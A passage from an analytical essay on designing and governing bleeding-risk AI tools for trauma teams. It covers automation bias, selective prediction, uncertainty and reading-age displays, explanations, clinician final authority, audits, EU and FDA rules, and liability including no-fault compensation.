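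Requiring less information before recommending actions that are easy to reverse would ease the trade-off between early and well-informed advice. A score based on the crew's readings might be good enough to justify asking the blood bank to get ready, because the team can easily cancel that request. The decision to transfuse could wait for the primary survey. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest holding back a recommendation until the system has enough information, unless the team's own delay is harming the patient.

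The tool could also help the team leader decide whether to wait for the next finding. It could estimate how likely that finding is to change the recommendation, how long it will take to get and how the patient might change in the meantime. For example, if a CT scan would take ten minutes and change the plan for one patient in 20, the leader could reasonably go ahead without it. This is still only a proposal, and clinicians could over-rely on these estimates too.

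### Hiding doubtful predictions

Selective prediction means withholding the system's output when it is likely to be wrong. Developers often test this on old data, assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will do as well as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states.

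The cases were 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the model made a poor prediction for at least one condition. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the screen replaced the poor predictions with the message "the model defers to you" but still showed predictions for the other conditions. They first had to confirm that they understood the message to be neutral.

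The results below are for the conditions on which the model did poorly.

| | No AI | Poor prediction shown | Poor prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the poor predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians who saw the neutral message left as many sick patients untreated as those who saw a wrong prediction. Accuracy was 5 points higher when the prediction was hidden than when it was shown. However, the researchers tested each AI group only against decisions made without AI, so this partial recovery in accuracy is less certain than the rise in missed treatment.

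Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have made those conditions come to mind more easily than the hidden one. This second problem could arise on a dashboard with several predictions, like the one in AI-TRiPS, but not in a tool with a single bleeding score. If the dashboard hid only the transfusion estimate, the leader might pay more attention to the other predictions.

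When the risk is missed bleeding, showing no prediction could therefore be as dangerous as showing a falsely reassuring one. Of the model's 135 predictions, 28 (about 21%) were poor. If a bleeding tool hid its prediction for 21% of bleeding patients, and the miss rate among them rose by the same 11 points, the team would miss about two more of every 100 bleeding patients. The predictions the tool did show would have to prevent at least that many misses before it helped.

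The experiment also gave the tool an advantage no real one has, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They also hid a few good predictions to make the system less perfect. A real tool would have to hide predictions based on its own confidence. That confidence might be high for the young cyclist whose blood pressure was still normal at the roadside, and the tool would then show a score it should have hidden.

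Experience with such tools may reduce the harm. Among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, the share of sick patients left untreated rose from 30% without AI to 43% with the prediction hidden. Among clinicians who had used it, the share rose only from 35% to 37%. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups. Most staff at a trauma center that has just installed its first bleeding tool would probably resemble the inexperienced group.

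The wording of the message might matter too. A leader who sees "No score: hemoglobin missing" knows why the space is blank and what to do about it, and the message is harder to read as "low risk". This is a guess, because Jabbour and colleagues tested only one message.

### Uncertainty and old readings

The tool can show a doubtful prediction with a warning instead of hiding it. Buçinca and colleagues tried this in their meal experiment by adding a line that gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low. People who saw this line did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation. The traffic-light ratings in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial worked better, but those physicians were reading written cases and also saw the model's benchmark accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that future interfaces for language models show uncertainty, though this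 is not a result of their analysis.

A warning helps only if it changes what the leader should do. Suppose a center transfuses when the risk is above 30%. Ranges of 5% to 12% and 50% to 80% both make the choice clear, even though the second is much wider. A range of 25% to 40% crosses the threshold, so the leader's own findings should decide. A display could therefore show "too close to call" when the range crosses the threshold and otherwise leave the range out. This message would be faster to read than two percentages, and it would address the complaint of the physician who said "medium risk" did not tell her whether to treat.

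The leader also needs to know how old the readings are. The range will not show this, and the cyclist's 5% risk, for example, was based on a roadside blood pressure. The display could put the age of the readings next to the score, as in "5%, from readings 15 minutes old".

Nobody seems to have tested whether labeling a reading with its age reduces over-reliance. The closest work is *Code Black* (2026), a design study in which emergency staff discussed timers that would appear at the edge of their view in an augmented-reality headset. They wanted timers for tasks such as chest compressions and medication, and specified when elapsed time should start to matter. Some warned that sounds would add noise and interfere with team conversation. By the same reasoning, a reading's age could stay unobtrusive until it passes a limit, then change color.

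The simplest remedy is to connect the score to the monitor so that it updates automatically. Findings entered by hand, such as an ultrasound result, would not update this way and would still need a timestamp.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the clinician see when the tool has reasoned badly. In Jabbour's earlier experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. Explanations did no better in the meal study, where participants saw the AI's estimates of carbohydrate and flavor. For meals the AI got wrong, they chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI.

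Mastrianni and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding less over-reliance with explanations and others finding more. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) likewise reports that types of explanation can reduce some biases and worsen others. One reason may be that many explanations add claims that users can't easily check. For example, it is hard to verify an estimate of flavor similarity by looking at a plate.

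In Everett's trial, the AI listed fever among a patient's symptoms, but the doctor noticed that the recorded temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual definition of fever. When the doctor pointed this out, the AI corrected itself. This is a single case, but it shows how an explanation can expose an error by stating a fact that the doctor can check against the record in a few seconds.

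For a bleeding score, the equivalent would be the two or three inputs that influenced it most. "Low risk: heart rate 75, pelvis not entered" would expose both typing errors in the motorcyclist's case. A counterfactual explanation, which states how the output would change if an input were different, could add "high risk if heart rate is above 120". Either would fit on one line, unlike a summary of the supporting research. Mastrianni and colleagues cite emergency physicians who doubted that they would have time to engage with such a summary.

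These short explanations can reveal a wrong input but not a relevant factor that the model leaves out. If the model doesn't include beta blocker use, it won't appear in the list of reasons, and a low score will look well supported.

### Which designs have faced a clock

Only two of these designs have been tested on trauma clinicians under a time limit, both in an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues in which 34 clinicians decided alone. One was the information display, and the other was the same display with a recommendation that arrived after the findings. The pathologists who worked under a 10-second countdown all saw the same kind of AI estimate, so that experiment did not compare designs. Swaroop and colleagues compared designs under time pressure, but with lay people.

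The doctors in Everett's study had an hour for up to six cases, and the researchers told them to put quality before quantity. The clinicians who tested selective prediction had no time limit, but they typically finished all nine cases and the questions in about 20 minutes. They chose to work quickly, whereas a trauma leader has to act before the patient gets worse.

Showing a prediction that is ready before the doctor looks is the radiology design most likely to do harm if a trauma center copies it unchanged. In radiology, the prediction is based on the whole finished scan, but for a patient who has just arrived, it is based on the crew's readings. People under time pressure also tend to stay close to the first answer they see. A trauma version should at least show how old its readings are and keep updating the prediction.

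Requiring doctors to make an independent reading before they consider the AI's answer is safer in pathology than in trauma, because a slide does not change while the doctor thinks. A bleeding patient can lose a lot of blood during the pause, so a trauma tool should ask for a provisional decision only when the team leader can give one without stopping work.

Selective prediction needs the most caution. A radiologist who gets no output still has the whole image and can ask a colleague to read it, but a trauma leader has only a few findings and little time. If she takes a missing score to mean that the patient is stable, he may go without blood. Until someone has tested selective prediction in simulated resuscitations, a tool that cannot give a reliable bleeding score should display the reason and the finding the leader should check.

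## Does having the final say keep the clinician in charge?

Even a well-designed display will sometimes show a wrong score, so most proposals for trauma AI leave the final decision to the clinician. Gauss and colleagues included this rule with their warning about automation bias. Bignami and colleagues report that Gauss's group wants AI to be strictly a decision-support tool and medical professionals to keep final authority.

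Giving a clinician the final say establishes who may decide. It protects the motorcyclist from a wrong bleeding score only if the team leader can tell that the score is wrong, has time to check it and feels free to reject it. She also has to learn, over many patients, when the tool fails. A hospital could support each of these conditions by changing how the team works.

| What final authority depends on | Safeguard |
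|---|---|
| The clinician can tell when the output is wrong | Training that includes wrong outputs |
| She has time to check | A named person who reads the tool, and a spoken challenge before acting |
| She can disagree without penalty | Protected overrides |
| She learns when the tool fails | Local validation, logs of overrides and audits |

The first three conditions must all hold at once. Suppose a leader would recognize 70% of wrong scores if she checked them, has time to check 60% of the time, and acts on her disagreement 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, she stops only 38% of wrong scores (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). Removing all fear of disagreement would raise that to 42%, while instead giving her time to check 90% of the time would raise it to 57%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a hospital should find out which condition is weakest before it pays for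 a safeguard.

### Recognizing a wrong output

Doctors can recognize a lot of bad advice under good conditions. They did so in the sepsis simulation by Festor and colleagues, where they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and nobody was hurrying them.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* argues that clinicians must be able to judge whether a recommendation is physiologically plausible. This test would expose a "low risk" label on a patient with a systolic pressure of 60, but the errors it misses are often the ones a leader most needs to catch. It would not have helped with the young cyclist at first, for example, because a 5% risk of major bleeding is plausible for a man with normal vital signs.

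Expertise helps, but an AI system's bias can continue to affect people's decisions after the system has stopped advising them. *Algor-ethics* (Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues, 2024), a perspective paper on AI in critical care, cites evidence of this effect.

Velicki and colleagues recommended adding wrong prompts to simulations for cardiac surgeons. A trauma course could run ten simulated patients and give three of them a wrong score. One error might come from a mistyped heart rate, another from a patient's beta blockers, and the third from a roadside reading that was never updated. Afterwards, the instructor would reveal which scores were wrong and which finding would have exposed each one. Research on lingering bias suggests that trainees might otherwise absorb the errors.

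The other seven scores also matter, particularly if some correctly contradict the trainee. Mastrianni's clinicians usually kept their wrong answers after correct advice, and a course of only machine failures could make that worse. An instructor should therefore count how often trainees reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

This kind of training is a reasonable proposal, but Velicki and colleagues did not test it. The evidence on general AI training is discouraging, since flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had completed it.

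European law now requires less training than it once did. The EU AI Act originally required organizations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires them only to take measures to help staff develop this understanding. The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every organization and would burden small ones. A hospital could probably meet the new requirement with an online course that includes no examples of incorrect bleeding scores.

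### Finding time to check

Comparing the heart rate in the tool with the one on the monitor takes a second, but a check that needs a CT scan may take longer than the patient has. Even quick checks require the leader to stop and reason about the output, and Montomoli and colleagues point out that urgency in critical care pushes doctors toward fast, intuitive thinking. A leader can therefore make the final decision by intuition in half a second, without checking anything.

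One remedy is for the team to name someone other than the leader to check the tool while the leader watches the patient. Before the ambulance arrives, this person would compare the tool's inputs with the crew's report. During the resuscitation, they would track how old the readings are and speak up when the score crosses a threshold or an input looks wrong. In the cyclist's case, they could have announced at six minutes that the 5% was still based on readings from the roadside.

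The arrangement has drawbacks. A small hospital may have nobody to spare at three in the morning, and a junior reader may hesitate to interrupt. The reader can also anchor the leader by calling out "low risk" without the reasons for doubting it. Saying "five percent, ambulance readings only, no ultrasound" takes a few seconds longer but helps the leader judge the estimate.

Nurses had greater influence in Wolf's simulated anesthetic emergencies, which indirectly supports the idea of a dedicated reader. The experiments closest to trauma could not test one, because Mastrianni's clinicians decided alone and Festor's doctors had only a researcher playing the nurse.

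A team can challenge a score aloud without adding another person. Before the team acts on a score, someone asks which finding does not fit it. If the score is low and the answer is "his pelvis is unstable", the leader has a reason to keep the blood coming. Someone should also ask this before the team rejects a score, because the tool may have picked up something the leader missed.

Challenges can also do harm. In Festor's simulation, the scripted nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept unsafe advice. Asking for a finding is safer than asking for an opinion because the rest of the team can check the patient for the finding. The team would have to reserve the challenge for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking an unstable patient to the scanner, because people who must ask the question before every action will soon stop listening to the answer.

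The closest experimental evidence comes from tests of cognitive forcing on lay people choosing ingredients. A trauma center could cheaply test the spoken version of cognitive forcing by running the same simulated cases with and without it, using both correct and incorrect scores.

### Disagreeing without penalty

A leader can have the formal right to overrule a tool and still be afraid to do it. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, suggest that a junior doctor may find overruling an AI tool much like overruling advice a senior colleague has given by phone. A surgical resident in Mastrianni's study described something similar, and some emergency physicians in the earlier interviews worried about having a recommendation they had not followed kept on record.

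An override stands out in a log even when the hospital designed the log to be neutral. Suppose the tool gives a patient a 60% risk of major bleeding, and the trauma team leader decides against a transfusion. If he dies, anyone who reviews the case will see that she rejected a warning. If the tool had given a 5% risk and she had followed it, the reviewer would see that her decision matched the tool's estimate.

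A protected override is a hospital's promise not to punish a clinician for reasonably disagreeing with the tool. The promise is useful only if the hospital judges her decision by what she knew at the time, regardless of what happened to the patient. The hospital should ask for her reasons only once the patient is stable, and accept a short answer such as "pale, confused, pressure falling". It also has to protect reasonable agreement, or a nervous doctor could start rejecting good advice to avoid punishment.

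A hospital can promise to protect clinicians who override the AI, but it cannot bind a court or a licensing board, or easily control what a consultant says to a resident in the corridor. This protection is a proposal that the anonymous online experiment with trauma clinicians could not test.

### Learning when the tool fails

A tool that worked where its developers trained it may fail elsewhere. Montomoli and colleagues call the cause "domain shift", a difference between the patients or practices in the training data and those where the tool is used. Their example is a model for acute kidney injury, trained mostly on patients whose kidneys received too little blood, that might do badly when the damage starts within the kidney. A bleeding model trained mostly on car crash patients could have the same problem in a city with many stabbings.

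Local validation means measuring the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients before anyone acts on its output. Researchers have found problems this way. In the hospital pilot of ShockMatrix, they discovered the model's weaker performance before any trauma leader had seen its predictions.

Such tests are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, found signs of anything beyond offline evaluation in only five of them. It recommends calibrating a model in the hospital that will use it, deciding in advance which action each threshold should trigger, and then monitoring the model for declining performance.

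#### Algorithmic stewardship

Montomoli and colleagues want hospitals to go further and supervise an algorithm from development through daily use. This supervision, which they call algorithmic stewardship, includes continuous audits and rules on accountability, transparency and fairness. They propose that hospitals set up Clinical AI Departments to lead the work, and argue that projects should start from a clinical need rather than from an existing algorithm that has no use yet.

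Their version of keeping a "human in the loop" covers much more than a final say at the bedside, including who controls how the algorithm learns, whether it learns simple tasks before complex ones, whether clinicians can interpret its output, and whether the tool fits their work. By the time a trauma team leader sees a bleeding score, other people have already made most of these choices. She can reject the score but cannot retrain the model or connect it to the monitor.

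*Algor-ethics* sets out a perspective and reports no trial of stewardship. The case for stewardship is still fairly strong, because one clinician sees too few patients to notice on her own that a tool is failing. Suppose a trauma center treats 30 patients with major bleeding a year. The developers say the tool misses 15% of such patients, but at this center it misses 30%. The center should then expect nine misses a year instead of four or five. If ten leaders share the work, each sees about three of the bleeding patients and, on average, fewer than one miss. A leader who sees a miss might reasonably put it down to bad luck.

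An audit of all 30 patients does better. If the center investigates whenever it finds nine or more misses in a year, the chance of an investigation is less than 3% for a tool that performs as promised and only about 57% for the failing tool. Several hospitals would find the problem sooner by pooling their records. Bignami and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Stonko and colleagues, which combines compatible trauma registries, independent audits and a national or regional coordinating body.

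#### What a log can miss

Logs of overrides miss automation bias because they leave out the wrong scores that clinicians accept. Suppose a center records 200 scores and its leaders override 20. Auditors who review those 20 can learn whether the leaders were right to disagree, but any wrong score that a leader followed is among the other 180. The center therefore also needs to review a random sample of accepted scores.

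Using the tool can also distort the audit. Montomoli and colleagues warn that decision support changes clinical practice, which can alter the tool's accuracy. If a high score prompts an early transfusion and surgery, so that the patient never needs a third unit of red cells, an audit that defines major bleeding as three units within an hour will count the score as a false alarm. If a low score delays blood and the patient dies before the third unit, the audit will count the score as correct. Someone has to read the charts of patients who died or deteriorated, because the worst cases would not show up in the transfusion count alone.

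### What the rules require

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Bignami and colleagues add that the Act requires logs, traceable decisions and monitoring after a product reaches the market, so that others can later examine what the system produced and how people controlled it. These duties support the first and last conditions for final authority, but none of them gives a team leader more time.

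A developer cannot avoid the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by promising that a doctor will review the output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, covers which systems count as high-risk. According to a law firm's analysis of the draft, Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a clinician's review does not change the classification of systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. High-risk systems are already required to have human oversight.

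The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties, including Article 14, and set two starting dates, depending on why a tool is high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the Omnibus was published on July 24, 2026, and takes effect three days later.

| Tool | Why it is high-risk | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding score that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Medical-device law (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
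| Software that ranks emergency patients but is not a medical device | Emergency triage (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Triage tool that is also a medical device | Both | No separate date |

The date for AI in medical devices is therefore August 2, 2028. This group probably includes nearly all software that advises on individual trauma patients, because only the lowest-risk devices avoid outside assessment. According to Osborne Clarke, a triage tool that is also a medical device must satisfy both sets of rules. Use in emergency triage is enough to make a tool high-risk, so the earlier date presumably applies to such a tool.

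The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bleeding score that a private hospital installs in July 2028 might therefore never have to meet Article 14 if its design doesn't change significantly.

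The arrangement could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make medical-device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

European data-protection law suggests a stricter standard for a final say. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A leader who cancels the blood after glancing at a 5% risk has not considered all the relevant data, even though she has the authority and competence to decide.

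Patients would have trouble using this right. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, finds no specific right in EU law to refuse automated medical decisions. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not those made with AI medical devices.

The presence of a clinician also affects what patients are told. Bignami and colleagues describe a framework by Rose and Shapiro under which autonomous systems require full consent, but systems with a clinician in the loop may require only notification. If the clinician just copies the AI's score, the patient gets this weaker protection without the check that was meant to justify it. The motorcyclist is too confused to consent either way, and emergency exceptions would cover his treatment.

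#### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a clinician can check the software's advice. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out which decision-support programs it regulates as medical devices. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes how the FDA interprets the law. The FDA reissued it on January 29, 2026, to replace a version published three weeks earlier.

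A program is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. According to FDA (2026), it must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgment without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the program.

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have enough time for that review. FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently.

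Several of the agency's examples are close to trauma care:

- software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and sounds an alarm
- software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is getting worse
- software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements in order to guide an immediate escalation of care

All of these remain devices. The agency also does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it still oversees one that does so for acute back pain caused by trauma. By the same logic, a bleeding score used during resuscitation would be a device even if a clinician always made the final decision.

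The claim that urgency increases automation bias is more definite than the experiments with time limits justify. The agency's other argument, that a clinician needs time to review a recommendation, is sounder because it holds whether urgency increases or reduces the bias. But classifying the score as a device only brings it under the agency's oversight and doesn't give the team leader who uses it any more time.

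To meet the fourth criterion, a program should alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. It would be useful for developers of bleeding scores to add the same alerts, although their products would still be devices.

#### Guidance from health bodies

The World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health is based on autonomy, safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. Bignami and colleagues take these principles to mean that AI should support clinical judgment, not replace it. The principles apply to all of medicine, so they don't specify how a trauma team should check a score in ten seconds.

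*Humanizing the pediatric intensive care unit through new technologies and artificial intelligence* describes a 2025 consensus statement on bringing AI into adult intensive care. In it, Cecconi and other intensive care specialists call for better education, shared information and fair allocation of resources. Trauma and emergency physicians could borrow from the statement, but an intensive care unit that monitors a patient for days has more chances to correct a bad score than a trauma team with 25 minutes.

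### Who should answer for a mistake

Suppose the motorcyclist dies because the leader followed a wrong score. Bignami and colleagues report that current regulations do not clearly define whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is responsible, which they describe as "distributed responsibility". The rule of final authority seems to make the leader responsible, because the person who made the decision should answer for it.

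There is a good argument for holding the clinician responsible. She is the only one of the three who can see that the patient is pale, and the prospect of blame gives her a reason to look. Holm and colleagues accept that a professional could be negligent for acting on obviously flawed advice. A rule that always excused people who followed the machine would encourage the habit of deferring to it, which critics of trauma AI fear.

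The opposing argument is that blame can make overruling the tool feel dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a paper on ethics and law with the same main title as the overview of reviews, explains that a doctor in Italy may be negligent if she relies uncritically on a machine's output or refuses without good reason to use a validated tool.

Which way the fear pushes her depends on how she expects others to judge the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the tool is right. Let *f* be her chance of blame if she follows wrong advice, and *o* her chance of blame if she overrides right advice. Following exposes her to a risk of (1 − *p*) × *f*, and overriding to a risk of *p* × *o*. A leader who thought only about blame would override when

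*p* < *f* / (*f* + *o*)

A clinician who wants only to avoid blame will weigh the blame she expects for following bad advice against the blame she expects for overriding good advice. If she expects equal blame for both mistakes, she overrides the tool whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If she expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override, she overrides only when she is at least 75% sure that the tool is wrong. If she expects three times as much blame for following bad advice, she follows the tool only when she is at least 75% sure that it is right. Clinicians also care about the patient, but the calculation shows why blaming them for mistakes can lead to either over-reliance or under-reliance.

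Heavier penalties have limits. Doubling the blame for both mistakes doesn't change the cutoff. It gives the leader a stronger reason to check, which helps if she has a minute to spare but otherwise only makes her more afraid.

#### Sharing the blame

Holm and colleagues give the example of a junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. She examines him, runs the tests and, following the department's guideline, consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives one diagnosis a 76% probability and recommends the matching treatment. The diagnosis fits the symptoms, so she accepts it. But the patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is very risky.

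Under ordinary negligence principles, the doctor is at fault for her error if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly. Holm and colleagues reply that the hospital set her up for the error by giving her too little time and directing her to trust the system. They think doctors in her position will predictably rely too much on the system's advice, and that most who do are not negligent.

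Each party should therefore be responsible for what it controls. In the cyclist's case, the hospital failed to connect the score to its monitor, and the leader failed to notice that the score was old. A developer who hid the age of the readings would share the fault. Holding each party accountable for its part would give it a reason to fix what it controls, including problems that a leader cannot fix during a resuscitation.

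When responsibility is shared, it is hard to prove who did what. Holm and colleagues point out that an injured patient in England might have to consider suing the hospital trust for both a doctor's negligence and an unsafe system of care, and suing the developer as well. Investigating these claims takes time and money. Sharing responsibility may be fairer to the doctor, but it may also leave the patient's family waiting years for an answer.

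#### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues prefer a no-fault system, which compensates patients for unexpected harm without requiring proof that anyone was to blame. New Zealand has had one since 1974. Injured patients there cannot sue for damages but can apply to a public body, which gathers the evidence and pays if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's underlying condition.

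No-fault compensation is attractive for AI because patients can be paid without anyone first having to separate the doctor's mistake from the tool's. Supporters also expect staff to report errors more readily when a report cannot start a lawsuit. If they are right, no-fault compensation would help clinicians disagree with a tool without penalty and help hospitals learn when it fails.

Critics of no-fault compensation object to its cost, because more patients qualify and savings on litigation may not cover the difference. In 2005 New Zealand removed a requirement to show medical error, and its reforms increased both access to compensation and spending on medical injuries. Critics also argue that a system without blame gives hospitals and doctors less reason to be careful. A country could partly answer this objection by keeping professional discipline for reckless conduct and requiring audits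 of the AI tools, but it would have to keep that discipline from bringing back the fear that no-fault compensation was meant to remove.

Another objection, that any no-fault system has to decide which harm counts as unexpected, is harder to answer in trauma. A man with a torn spleen and a broken pelvis might have died even with perfect care, so his family would still have to show that the delay in giving blood, not the crash, caused his death.
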